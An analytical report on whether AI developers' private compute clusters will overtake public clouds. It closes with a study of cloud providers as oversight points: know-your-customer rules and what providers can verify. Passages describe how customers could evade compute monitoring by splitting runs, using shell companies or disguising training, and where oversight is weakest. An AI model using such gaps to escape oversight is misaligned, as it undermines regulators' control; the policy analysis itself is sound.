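Excluding the unclear contracts, 72% of the money goes to clouds if SpaceX counts as a cloud company. Without SpaceX, the cloud share is 54%. Some of the contract values are minimum payments and others are upper limits, and a contract for chips alone buys more computing per dollar than one that includes the building and power.

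Measuring by power avoids that last problem. Anthropic will directly lease 4.5 GW of TPUs, about 30% of its 15 GW of commitments, which leaves roughly 70% for the clouds and SpaceX. The AMD chips would raise the direct share somewhat. By either measure, Anthropic is adding a large private fleet but remains mainly a cloud customer.

It also has cloud contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft that require minimum payments and run until 2033 or later. Its contract with SpaceX is the easiest to leave, and if it does leave, the direct share of its remaining capacity will rise even without new leases.

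### OpenAI in late 2026

OpenAI has filed confidentially for its own share sale, so less is publicly known about its contracts than about Anthropic's. In September 2026, Epoch AI described OpenAI as still renting its compute, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. OpenAI also signed contracts with Google in 2025 and Amazon in February 2026.

Its best-known sites belong to Stargate, a programme of very large data centres for OpenAI. Only one Stargate campus, Oracle's dedicated cluster in Abilene, Texas, was operating in September 2026, and it was less powerful than Rainier's Indiana campus.

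Epoch AI reports that OpenAI expects its capacity to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 GW by the end of the year, capacity would have to grow 2.5-fold each year from 1.9 GW. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, about triple its 2025 spending. Neither the capacity forecast nor the spending figure shows how much computing capacity OpenAI will own.

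OpenAI's chip plans could change its position. It has agreed to use AMD's GPUs, and Broadcom is making a custom chip for it. The clusters that use these chips will be private only if OpenAI buys or leases the chips directly, as Anthropic does with its TPUs.

### How a contract can change a site's category

Hut 8 is developing two sites for Anthropic. River Bend will count as private, while the site in Nueces County, Texas, will count as public cloud because Anthropic is renting its computing from the neocloud Lambda in a $35 billion deal. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic seals $44 billion cloud deal with Nvidia-backed Lambda*, Nvidia would reportedly hold the lease on the Nueces County building. The sites have the same developer and user and could look almost the same from outside, so a satellite image could not show which is private and which is public cloud.

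| Site | Supplier of the chips | User | Category in the hosting comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Rainier, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | Public cloud (dedicated) |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | Public cloud (dedicated) |
| Nueces County, Texas | Lambda | Anthropic | Public cloud (dedicated) |
| Colossus 1, Tennessee | SpaceX | Anthropic | Depends on whether SpaceX is a cloud company |
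| River Bend, Louisiana | Big Sky | Anthropic | Private |

A site's user can also change before it opens. Microsoft signed a letter of intent in March 2026 for Nscale's Monarch campus in West Virginia, then withdrew. Anthropic took its place and agreed to pay $45 billion over six years for 460 MW, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Ramps Up Infrastructure Spending Ahead Of IPO, Says Report*. Nscale is a neocloud, so the site counts as public cloud with either customer. But a forecast that adds up developers' plans would have to move 460 MW to Anthropic's total, even though what Nscale builds would not change.

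Ownership can also change without any chips moving. Big Sky will own its 875,000 chips for the first five years, so a count by owner would list them under an investment vehicle that trains no models. If Anthropic then pays the $95, the same count will list them under Anthropic, which will appear to have suddenly acquired one of the largest fleets of its kind. The hosting comparison avoids this jump because it counts directly leased and owned chips the same way.

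How to classify SpaceX remains a problem. If it rents out 1.3 million H100-equivalents, calling it a cloud company moves them from the private total to the public one. That changes the gap between the two by 2.6 million, more than Meta's whole fleet at the end of 2025. To show such shifts, a count would need to list each cluster's owner, user and direct leaseholder, and the date on which each contract can end.

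## Projections of when private clusters would overtake public clouds

Private clusters held an estimated 27% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The date when they could overtake public clouds depends on that share and on how fast both grow.

### The crossover formula

Let *s* be the private share at the start, and count everything else as public cloud. If private capacity grows by a factor *g* each year and cloud capacity by a factor *h*, then after *t* years the private side has *s* × *g*^*t* and the cloud side has (1 − *s*) × *h*^*t*. Setting the two equal and taking logarithms gives the time to the crossover:

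*t* = ln((1 − *s*) ÷ *s*) ÷ ln(*g* ÷ *h*)

If *s* is below a half and *g* is no larger than *h*, the crossover never comes. With a private share of 27%, private capacity quadrupling each year and cloud capacity tripling, the formula gives:

ln(0.73 ÷ 0.27) ÷ ln(4 ÷ 3) = 0.995 ÷ 0.288 ≈ 3.5 years

The table applies the same arithmetic to other inputs. None of the dates is a published forecast.

| Private share at end of 2025 | Private growth per year | Cloud growth per year | Years to crossover | Date |
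|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27% | 4 | 3 | 3.5 | Mid-2029 |
| 27% | 3.3 | 3 | 10 | 2036 |
| 27% | 3 | 3 | Never | |
| 40% | 4 | 3 | 1.4 | Spring 2027 |
| 40% | 3.3 | 3 | 4.3 | Early 2030 |

The growth rates affect the crossover date only through their ratio. If a chip shortage cut them from 4 and 3 to 2 and 1.5, the date would stay the same, but private clusters and public clouds would both be far smaller at that point than without the shortage.

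The projected crossover date depends most on the ratio of private to public growth. With public compute growing 3x a year, lowering private growth from 4x to 3.3x triples the wait, and at 3x private clusters never catch up. The starting share matters less when the growth rates are far apart. An extra percentage point of private share at the start brings the crossover forward by about two months if private compute grows 4x a year, and by more than six months if it grows 3.3x.

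### Josh You's projection

The factors of 4 and 3 come from an illustration that Josh You, a researcher at Epoch AI, published in May 2026. He supposed that the two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, used 20% of the world's AI compute, and that their compute would quadruple every year, as OpenAI's had, while the world's tripled. Their share would double in about two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. He called the illustration naïve, and its growth rates couldn't continue past 5.6 years, when the two companies would be using all of the world's AI compute.

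You's shares are based on who uses the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rented nearly all of theirs in 2025, so they could reach 80% of the world's AI compute with all of that capacity still in public clouds. If they instead leased 30% of it directly, roughly the direct share of Anthropic's commitments by power, that would be 24% of the world total. Even if private owners such as Meta held all of the remaining 20%, the private share would be only 44%.

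There is another catch in borrowing his numbers. The factor of 3 describes the whole world's stock, private clusters included. If the world's stock triples while private capacity quadruples from a 27% share, cloud capacity grows by a factor of only 2.6 in the first year, and by less each year after that. With *w* for the world's growth, the private share passes half after:

ln(0.5 ÷ *s*) ÷ ln(*g* ÷ *w*) = ln(0.5 ÷ 0.27) ÷ ln(4 ÷ 3) ≈ 2.1 years

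The crossover would then come in early 2028, about 16 months sooner than in the table. Using a world growth rate in the crossover formula instead of a cloud growth rate therefore gives a date that is too late.

The more serious difficulty is that the factor of 4 is the growth rate of OpenAI's compute use. OpenAI rents its compute, so this rate doesn't measure how fast private clusters grew.

### Moving from renting to direct leasing

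Private clusters can also gain when a developer stops renting and leases chips directly, as Anthropic is starting to do. To include this, let a fraction *m* of cloud capacity move to the private side each year, and let *r* be the ratio of private to cloud capacity. A year later the ratio is:

new *r* = ((*g* ÷ *h*) × *r* + *m*) ÷ (1 − *m*)

The crossover comes when *r* reaches 1. A private share of 27% means that *r* starts at 0.37, which gives these waiting times in years:

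| Private and cloud growth | No transfer | 5% a year | 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | Never | 7.4 | 3.6 |
| 3.3 and 3 | 10.4 | 4.4 | 2.7 |
| 4 and 3 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 1.8 |

With a steady transfer, private clusters can overtake the clouds without growing any faster of their own accord.

Few existing chips would move from public clouds to private clusters. When Anthropic gives up a rental, the cloud company keeps the chips and looks for another tenant, so public clouds' total compute doesn't fall. But when chips are scarce, a TPU that Anthropic leases directly is one that Google can't install for its cloud customers. The transfer is better understood as new chips going to private clusters instead of clouds.

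Anthropic's direct leases cover 4.5 GW of TPUs, or about 6.3 million H100-equivalents using Epoch AI's conversion for an earlier order. If the world's stock of AI compute grows by a factor of 2.5 to 3 a year from 20 million H100-equivalents, it will reach 125 to 180 million at the end of 2027. Even if all of Anthropic's leased chips were running by then, which is optimistic, they would make up 3.5% to 5% of the total. A transfer of 5% a year would require about one programme of that size in 2027 and two or three in 2028.

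### Whether private fleets are outgrowing the clouds

Nobody publishes a growth rate for private clusters. But the 27% consists of chips at Google, Meta and xAI (now part of SpaceX), and each company has given some indication of its plans.

Google told investors in February 2026 that just over half of its machine-learning compute would go to its cloud business that year, according to Epoch AI. The share was around half in 2025. So the compute Google keeps for itself is growing no faster than the compute it gives its cloud business.

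Meta seems to be growing at about the industry's average pace. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts its capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026 at $34.9 billion, up 80% from a year earlier, compared with an 84% increase for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together. The market-research firm TrendForce expected Meta's spending to grow by about 85% over the whole year and that of nine large companies by 79% (Evertiq, *AI boom pushes hyperscaler CapEx towards USD 830 billion in 2026*). These figures may understate Meta's later growth because it will also lease sites in which it owns only a 20% share, in Texas from 2028 and in Louisiana from 2029.

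SpaceX has rented out most of its chips, so its private fleet has shrunk.

If Google's own fleet and Meta's grow only as fast as the world's total, they will still hold about 24% of the stock at the end of 2027. Anthropic's direct leases would raise the private share to 28% or 29%, barely more than in 2025. To reach half by then, private clusters would need another 26 to 41 million H100-equivalents, or 19 to 29 GW at the same conversion rate. OpenAI forecasts a total of "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027, but it rents its compute. A crossover before 2028 is therefore very unlikely, unless a large share of the chips whose use is unknown are already private.

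After that, the outcome depends on whether developers keep growing faster than the industry and whether they lease more of their capacity directly. Anthropic's lead in growth already looks set to narrow. The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom’s most vital resource* cites two people with knowledge of the company's plans, who said it should have more than 3.5 GW in 2026 and aims to double that in 2027. Anthropic had 1.4 GW at the end of 2025, so its electrical power would grow 2.5-fold in 2026 and 2-fold in 2027. OpenAI's computing power grew about a third faster than its electrical power, because newer chips do more work per watt. With the same improvement, Anthropic's computing power would grow about 3.3-fold in 2026 and 2.7-fold in 2027. The 2027 rate would be slower than that of the world's stock in 2025, which Epoch AI estimates tripled that year. However, 3.5 GW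 is a lower bound, and some outside forecasts put Anthropic at 5 or 6 GW by the end of 2026.

The leading developers will also find it harder to grow as their share of the world's compute rises. Epoch AI points out that long-term contracts already tie up much of the world's cloud capacity, so a developer may have to buy out someone else's contract. Prices per GPU-hour rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. Once OpenAI and Anthropic use most of the world's compute, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's total. For them to keep quadrupling their compute beyond that point, total AI spending would have to more than double every year, even allowing for cheaper chips. In You's view, this would be possible only if AI greatly sped up economic growth.

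### Sites that open late

A short delay can postpone the crossover by years if it affects only the private side. Suppose private clusters run six months behind schedule and the clouds do not. Private capacity that quadruples each year doubles in six months, so at any moment there would be half as much of it as planned:

ln(2 × 0.73 ÷ 0.27) ÷ ln(4 ÷ 3) ≈ 5.9 years

The wait grows from 3.5 years to 5.9. If both sides slipped by six months, it would grow by only six months.

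Direct leasing can go wrong in more ways than renting, because the building, chips and power come from different companies and must all be ready at the same time. Anthropic calls this a structural risk to its timing and liquidity in its prospectus, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek account of Financial Times reporting. Some payments are due before the chips are running. But the developers Anthropic has chosen work fast. At River Bend, Hut 8 built most of the substation in four months and the main building's steel frame in four months or less.

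Public clouds face delays too. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion, to $170 billion, because other companies were late delivering capacity. The cut is only 3% of the plan, and there is no comparable figure for private sites, so the evidence doesn't show whether public clouds or private clusters are further behind schedule.

### Capital expenditure and cash flow

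The largest builders are close to spending more than they earn. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and plan to spend $720–740 billion for the year. Fitzgerald calculates that their combined free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, was $62 billion over the previous twelve months, 70% less than a year before. Free cash flow for the quarter was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta.

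*Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* (Saxena, 2026) reports an equity analyst's forecast that the same four companies will invest $1.8 trillion through 2028, about $600 billion more than their businesses generate. That total looks low, because their plans for 2026 plus the $1 trillion that Fitzgerald thinks likely for 2027 would nearly reach it by the end of 2027.

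Bank of America's less alarming estimate is that the hyperscalers will spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027 and fall about $163 billion short of covering that from their own cash, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. If lenders refused to fund the gap, spending would still be about $1 trillion, over a third more than in 2026. Chips get roughly 30% more cost-effective each year, so the hyperscalers could then add perhaps 1.8 times as much computing power as in 2026. Lenders haven't refused so far. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of investment-grade bonds in the first nine months of 2026.

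Tighter credit would slow private clusters too, perhaps more than public clouds. Some of these clusters are at Google and Meta, which face the same credit constraints as the clouds. New private fleets depend even more on borrowed money. For example, Macquarie and GIC are relying on Anthropic's promise to pay rent (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them*), and thezvi notes that its bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade.

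Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the capacity arrives, more than twice its annualized revenue in mid-2026. Anthropic says it will have $213 billion in cash and investments after its share offering, enough to pay for those five deals for about two years. After that, it will need continued revenue growth or more loans.

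### Power, parts and permits

Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, said in September 2026 that "we're in a huge shortage of the power and labor needed" for AI, The Indian Express reports. Anthropic also warns in its prospectus of shortages of chips and equipment, and of grid connections being delayed by permits, lawsuits and supply problems, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*.

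Component shortages raise prices, so the same spending buys less computing. Evertiq reports that higher component prices accounted for about $25 billion, or 13%, of the $190 billion that Microsoft planned to invest at one point in 2026.

If supply falls short, whether private clusters overtake public clouds depends on which buyers get supplied. Cloud companies buy in larger amounts and have longer relationships with suppliers, and Google helps design the TPUs that Anthropic leases. Former bitcoin miners have land with an existing grid connection, which cloud companies also want.

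Anthropic has also tried to avoid depending on the grid, and some of its planned sites will have their own gas-fired generators. According to Global Data Center Hub, some of its power and data-centre contracts run for 20 years, with no cap on the fuel costs it must cover. Its chip leases last five years. A company that has promised to pay for a site's power until the 2040s has a strong reason to install new chips there when the first ones wear out, so these contracts could keep capacity in private clusters for several generations of hardware.

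They also add a cost to private sites that renting avoids. Anthropic has pledged to pay for all the grid upgrades that its data centres need, but IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* notes that the company is still working out how to treat capacity it leases in existing data centres. The rules on connections may change for everyone. On 18 June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates electricity transmission between US states, ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform how they connect data centres and other large users.

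Local opposition is growing too. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος reports that in the US midterm elections of November 2026, voters backed candidates and ballot measures that would stop data-centre construction. Such measures most affect developers starting their own fleets, because they need new sites or a landlord who has them, while public clouds can put new AI chips into some of their existing halls.

### Pauses in training

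A pause in training would leave existing chips with their owners, so it wouldn't directly change the private share, but it could reduce demand for more chips. Tom's Hardware estimates that training, research and internal use took at least 66% of Anthropic's computing budget in the first half of 2026, and serving customers at most 27%. A long pause would free much of the larger portion, and some of it could go to customers Anthropic had been unable to serve.

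New orders would probably fall more slowly than use. Observer's *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026) reports that roughly 80% of the obligations in an earlier, confidential version of Anthropic's prospectus were impossible to cancel or payable regardless of use. Rentals from SpaceX would be the easiest for Anthropic to cut. In thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic will not slow down on its own and wants any pacing of AI development to apply across the industry. An industry-wide pause would slow the growth of both private clusters and public clouds.

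### Double counting

Bajarin's warning that one cluster can appear in the reports of four companies applies with special force to crossover dates. OpenAI and Anthropic used about 2.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, nearly all of them rented. Suppose a forecaster takes the developers' own capacity figures as private and the cloud companies' figures as cloud. The rented chips then appear on both sides:

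- Private: 5.4 + 2.9 = 8.3 million
- Cloud: 14.6 million, with nothing subtracted
- Private share: 8.3 ÷ 22.9 = 36%

With growth factors of 4 and 3, this mistake alone brings the crossover forward from 3.5 years to about 2.

Spending can be double-counted just as easily. Global Data Center Hub explains that several measures of committed spending in Anthropic's prospectus overlap, so adding them overstates the commitments. IBTimes UK points out that a total of $807 billion from MarketWatch, a financial news site, combined firm commitments with spending that may never happen.

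A label can cause a similar error without double counting. TrendForce's $830 billion total for nine "cloud service providers" includes Meta, whose planned $125–145 billion is about a sixth of the total and goes mostly to private clusters. Treating the whole total as investment in public clouds would overstate that investment and understate investment in private clusters by the same amount.

### Why the clouds may stay ahead

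Public clouds are also growing while developers build their own clusters. Amazon's cloud division invested $51.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as a year earlier, and Amazon told investors that the division's revenue could grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, Fitzgerald reports. Revenue at Microsoft's Azure rose by 48%. Much of this growth comes from developers that might later move their work to their own clusters.

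AI developers' existing contracts guarantee some cloud spending for years. Anthropic must pay Google $111 billion and Microsoft $31 billion by 2033, and Amazon $110 billion by 2036. Spread evenly, that is about $31 billion a year, nearly the same as the $32 billion a year it will pay to lease chips directly. At the $13 billion per gigawatt that OpenAI paid on average in 2025, $31 billion would rent about 2.4 GW. These minimum payments ensure that Anthropic remains a large cloud customer, but not that most of its computing stays in public clouds.

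Flexibility is the strongest economic argument for renting. Anthropic buys compute 12 to 18 months ahead, when it can't know how much it will need. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called the range of possible needs a "cone of uncertainty". A direct lease costs about $9 billion per gigawatt a year, including a rough estimate for the site and electricity, or $45 billion over five years. At OpenAI's average price, the same money would rent a gigawatt for three and a half years. A developer that turned out to need the capacity for only two years would have done better to rent, and if it had leased the building for 20 years, it would still owe rent on the building too.

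Ordinary companies also choose between renting and owning compute, on a smaller scale. The consulting firm Deloitte recommends the public cloud for experiments, sudden peaks in demand and variable training work, and a company's own machines for steady inference. It suggests that owning may become cheaper once cloud bills exceed 60% to 70% of the cost of buying equivalent systems.

An owner that builds too much can also rent out the excess, but this moves those chips to the cloud side. SpaceX has already done this on a large scale. Counting its whole fleet as cloud lowers the private share at the end of 2025 from 27% to 24% and delays the 2029 crossover by half a year. Meta may follow, and Deloitte expects companies with their own "AI factories" to sell spare capacity too. Owners of larger private fleets stand to gain more from renting out idle chips, which could keep the private share down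 even if developers and other users build a great deal.

### Why private clusters may catch up

The largest rental contracts require minimum payments, which remove much of the flexibility of renting. Only SpaceX lets Anthropic leave on short notice, and it charges about $30 billion per gigawatt a year. At that price, 18 months of renting costs as much as five years of direct leasing. A developer that is confident it will need the capacity for more than 18 months therefore has little reason to keep renting, and Anthropic has underestimated its needs more often than it has overestimated them.

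Direct leasing can also give a developer more choice of chips, whereas a cloud contract usually ties it to those its supplier has chosen. Global Data Center Hub reports that Anthropic's strategy is to commit to buildings early and to chips later. Anthropic already runs its models on four families of chips, so it can equip a building it leases today with whichever offers the best value when the halls are ready. The first data centre under this programme opened in 2026.

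Developers also want to depend less on cloud companies that compete with them and could keep scarce chips for their own products. For a developer that "consistently" has more demand than compute, waiting longer for chips could mean losing customers. This argument gets stronger as developers grow, because a cloud company has more to fear from a rival that uses several gigawatts than from a start-up.

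Deloitte lists other companies' reasons for running their own systems, including laws that require data to stay in a country, the protection of trade secrets, and equipment that requires a response within 10 milliseconds, too quickly for a distant data centre to provide. Bajarin sees growth in AI servers shifting away from the hyperscalers, towards neoclouds and companies that run their own systems. Only the companies running their own systems would add to private capacity, and he describes them as the hardest part of the market to measure.

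Chip suppliers are making the switch easier. Google had to pay for a stock of TPU systems to sell in the third quarter of 2026, which contributed to its negative cash flow. Each system that a developer buys from Google for its own use adds to private compute, even though Google is one of the largest cloud companies. But developers still depend partly on cloud companies. Without Google's guarantee of the lease, lenders would probably have charged Hut 8 more than 6.2% to finance River Bend, making direct leasing less of a bargain.

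## Studies of cloud providers as a point of oversight

A cloud company knows who rents its chips and can cut them off. If private clusters gained on the public clouds, less AI work would pass through cloud companies. How much oversight would be lost depends on what these companies can see and do. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim examined this in a 2023 paper and, with six co-authors, in a 2024 paper.

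### The case for know-your-customer rules

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that companies renting out large amounts of AI computing follow rules like those for banks, which have to establish who their customers are, keep records on them and report suspicious activity. At the time, US cloud companies had no duty to check who was using their most advanced chips, so a Chinese company that couldn't legally buy the chips could still rent them. Egan and Heim thought rentals were easier to control than exports because a provider can end a rental at any time, while a government can't recall a chip that has left the country.

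The rule would apply only to customers whose total number of operations passed a threshold. Egan and Heim suggested starting at the amount used for models like GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million to train. Providers bill by the chip-hour, so they could calculate the total without looking at a customer's code or data. They would receive alerts when a customer reached 50% and 80% of the threshold. The checks would cover the customer's directors, its ultimate owners and the purpose of the work. A customer that reached the threshold without passing them would lose access.

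Customers might hide behind shell companies or split a large job among several providers, much as bank customers split deposits to stay under a $10,000 reporting limit. Egan and Heim want providers to share information to catch this, although US antitrust law may restrict such sharing. Reporting rules also need enforcement. US regulators did not enforce the bank reporting rules for over a decade, and compliance was low until a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985.

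### The premise in late 2026

The proposal depends on AI developers renting their computing power. Egan and Heim wrote that AI needs so much of it that building and maintaining data centres is "impractical for most" developers.

Renting compute is still standard practice for most developers, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers*. Anthropic (2025) announced a $50 billion programme of data centres with Fluidstack in Texas and New York, a thousand times the estimated cost of training GPT-4. But it has also reportedly agreed, within a week, to about $80 billion of rentals from Lambda and Nscale, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic just made a staggering $35 billion bet on Claude*.

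But the threshold would apply to only a handful of the largest developers, so the premise needs to hold for them rather than for "most developers". Of the five whose computing Epoch AI estimated for the end of 2025, Google DeepMind, Meta's lab and SpaceXAI used their parent companies' own fleets. These three had 3.2 million of the five developers' 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 52%. The premise therefore already failed for about half of the computing that matters most to the scheme.

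Anthropic's direct leasing further weakens the case for cloud providers as a point of oversight. Vaughan's *The Attractive Economics Behind Anthropic Data Center Sprint* puts the data-centre leasing deals the company has signed at $530 billion. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος reports that its founders told investors its future spending on computing may look irresponsibly large at first glance. A developer doesn't need to be able to build a data centre if landlords and lenders will do it in return for a promise to pay. Very few developers can make a promise of that size, but they are the ones Egan and Heim wanted to watch.

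### What a provider can see in each role

Heim and colleagues give compute providers four roles in overseeing AI developers: securing models and hardware, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and enforcing rules. They interviewed six providers and read the privacy policies of companies including Amazon, CoreWeave and Fluidstack to find out what data the providers already hold.

To secure a cluster, the provider guards the building, controls who can touch the hardware and runs the network. It can measure how much data leaves but can't read it, so a stolen model could be hard to distinguish from ordinary traffic. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) puts the parameters of the leading openly available models at about 1 terabyte. Heim and colleagues think that if the customer also does its part, current security would stop most opportunistic attackers but almost certainly not hackers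 working for a government.

Record keeping requires little change because providers already store customers' names and payment details, the hardware they order and the hours they use it. Customers can fake some identity details, but billing data is hard to fake. After an accident or attack, these records could link the computing to a real company, but they don't show what the computing was for.

Verification begins with the amount of computing, which a provider can estimate from the same billing data:

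operations = number of chips × peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved × seconds of use

A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations for a training run. Heim and colleagues calculate that a customer would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days to reach it, at 34% of peak speed. That looks too high. At the H100's 16-bit rate of about 10^15 operations per second, the formula gives:

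10^26 ÷ (10^15 × 0.34 × 7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 38,000 chips

A provider that used the higher number as its warning line would overlook customers with 40,000 or 50,000 chips.

Chip-hours alone aren't enough to distinguish one large training run from many small ones, or from running a model for the public. Power and network readings can help, because during training thousands of chips work at a fairly constant rate and exchange data in regular patterns, with little outside traffic. In one experiment that Heim and colleagues cite, software distinguished AI workloads of ten different designs with 95% accuracy. Researchers had mostly run those workloads themselves on a few types of hardware, so real customers' workloads would probably be harder to classify. Even a 5% error rate may be too high if a false alarm means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. A customer can also disguise a training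 run, though this usually makes the run less efficient.

A cloud provider can't see which model a customer is training, what data the customer is using, or whether the customer has tested the model for safety. Some recent chips have a sealed area that could let a customer prove one of these facts without revealing anything else, but nobody has fully validated this method in commercial use.

Splitting a training run among cloud providers would hide its size from each of them, but Heim and colleagues thought this impractical. A new generation of models usually takes about ten times as much computing as the last, so if the threshold were just above what today's models use, a developer would need more than ten large providers to keep every share below it. Anthropic already rents from six cloud companies, counting SpaceX, but to split a run among them it would also have to make their clusters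 work together.

Enforcement is technically the simplest role, since a provider can close an account or reduce the number of chips a customer gets. But it can't block one dangerous model and leave the customer's other work running, because it would need to know which model is which.

### Dedicated, leased and owned clusters

A dedicated cluster is easier to monitor than an ordinary cloud in one way, because the provider can attribute all of the site's power use and network traffic to its only customer. Amazon can do this at any Project Rainier site where Anthropic is the only user.

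Billing data, however, are less informative, because an invoice under a minimum-payment contract like Anthropic's with Amazon may show only what the customer was entitled to use. A chip-hour threshold also loses most of its value at this scale. Colossus 1, with 276,000 H100-equivalents, could perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days at 34% of peak speed, so any customer renting the whole site would pass the threshold within two weeks, whatever it was doing. The provider would have to rely on power and network readings instead, and if the customer runs all the software on the machines, the provider may have no readings from inside them.

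In a directly leased cluster, several companies each have part of the information a cloud company would have. At River Bend, the operator, Fluidstack, could guard the site and log power and network use, but it acts for Anthropic. Hut 8 can see the building and its total power draw but not what the chips are doing. Big Sky owns the chips, so it has a financial interest in knowing that they exist and work. Broadcom knows how many it has shipped.

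A power supplier could meter the site and, in an emergency, shut it down. This check is weaker where Anthropic installs its own gas generators, because there may be no outside company measuring all the electricity. Lenders could make inspections a condition of their loans. But they and the chip owner get their money back only if the developer keeps paying, so they have a reason not to shut a cluster down. Broadcom has an even stronger reason, because it could owe billions if Anthropic failed to pay.

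A developer that wholly owns its cluster holds all four roles. The chip vendor and the power supplier have some information, but no outside company routinely sees how the chips are used.

The table shows who could perform each role. Heim and colleagues don't assess landlords, power suppliers or lenders, so these entries are inferences from what each company controls.

| Role | Dedicated cluster | Directly leased cluster | Wholly owned cluster | Outsiders who could take on part of it |
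|---|---|---|---|---|
| Securing | Cloud company, with the developer | Developer and the operator it hires; landlord for the building | Developer | Auditor, by testing the defences |
| Keeping records | Cloud company | Developer; partial records at the operator and chip owner | Developer | Chip vendor, for chips sold; power supplier, for electricity |
| Verifying | Cloud company, for the amount and probably the type of work | Developer, unless the operator shares its readings | Developer | Auditor or regulator with access to the readings |
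| Enforcing | Cloud company | Developer; chip owner or landlord if the contract allows | Developer | Power supplier, by cutting off the site; chip vendor, by withholding new chips |

Verification is the hardest of a cloud provider's oversight roles to replace. A power supplier can't tell training from other heavy use with much confidence, and a chip vendor's sales records don't show how the chips are used. An outside auditor could verify use, and with the developer's permission could go further than a cloud company by examining code, training data and safety tests. The auditor would still depend on the developer for access, and for its fee if the developer hired it.

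### Companies that provide compute to themselves

Under Heim and colleagues' broad definition of a compute provider, Meta could not avoid the rules by calling its use internal or by not naming itself as a customer. In the earlier paper, Egan and Heim thought it could be desirable for large technology companies to keep records of their internal use, but they left the question to further research and expected that the US government would need additional legal authority.

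This definition places the duties on the company but doesn't provide a second party to check its compliance. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that when the developer and the provider are the same firm, it may have an incentive to report falsely, which weakens verification and enforcement. Security should suffer less, since a developer has its own reasons to protect a valuable model from theft.

They suggest that regulators inspect such companies directly and protect employees who report violations. They also point to finance, where regulators face a similar problem with corporations that run their own banks. A government could license compute providers and make access to the newest chips depend on compliance. A registry of chip sales would let officials compare the chips a company bought with the clusters it declared. All of this requires a regulator with the staff and expertise to do work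 that a public cloud provider would otherwise do first.

### Data centres outside the United States

Cloud companies can also extend a government's reach abroad, because a country can claim authority over its own companies wherever they operate. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) estimated how far this could extend US authority. Two of the eight authors work at RAND, a US research organisation.

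One study used an AI search tool to look for computing projects in 193 countries, asking the same question each time. When the tool found nothing clear, the researchers searched Google and industry databases. They checked the results by hand, which left 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, with data up to the third quarter of 2024. Few projects disclosed their chips, so the researchers used investment value as a proxy for computing capacity.

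| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment value | Share of value in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| US company | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese company | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Domestic company (outside the US and China) | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Unknown | 53% | 36% | 25% |

With over a third of the value unassigned, the US share could be anywhere from 48% to 84%. It is 75% of the value whose operator is known. Richardson and colleagues combine the 48% with an estimate that 54% of the world's capacity is inside the United States, which would put 76% of the total within reach of US law:

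0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48 ≈ 0.76

The 54% comes from Synergy's count of hyperscale data centres, so it may not hold for smaller sites. The sample is also getting old. It covers $360 billion of investment, about half of what Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend in 2026 alone. It probably also misses many Chinese projects, which would overstate the US share.

A legal claim is also weaker than control, because the host country can make its own claim. Operators differ in how much they know about their customers' computing. The researchers treated Equinix as an operator by default, but it mainly rents out space and power and would know much less than Amazon would.

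The study doesn't separate operators that are AI developers from other operators. If a US developer ran its own site abroad, the United States could still give it orders, so the 48% would not change. But the orders would go to the same company they were meant to restrain, and there would be no independent operator to report a violation.

A local operator, by contrast, may be fully independent of the developer, but the host government has the main authority over it and the United States has little. US export controls could still limit which chips it buys, since every AI project with known GPUs used American designs, but they have much less effect on chips already installed. The US government can at least give orders to an American customer. This may soon matter, as Tom's Hardware cites a CNBC report that Anthropic has explored renting sites of 20 to 30 MW in the UK and the Nordic countries.

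### Finding and inspecting large sites

Governments can oversee AI compute without going through a cloud company if they can find the chips themselves. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of AI computing power. He describes a system in which governments would move all AI clusters above a certain size into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, and ban training runs above a threshold. Such a system would work in much the same way whoever owned the chips.

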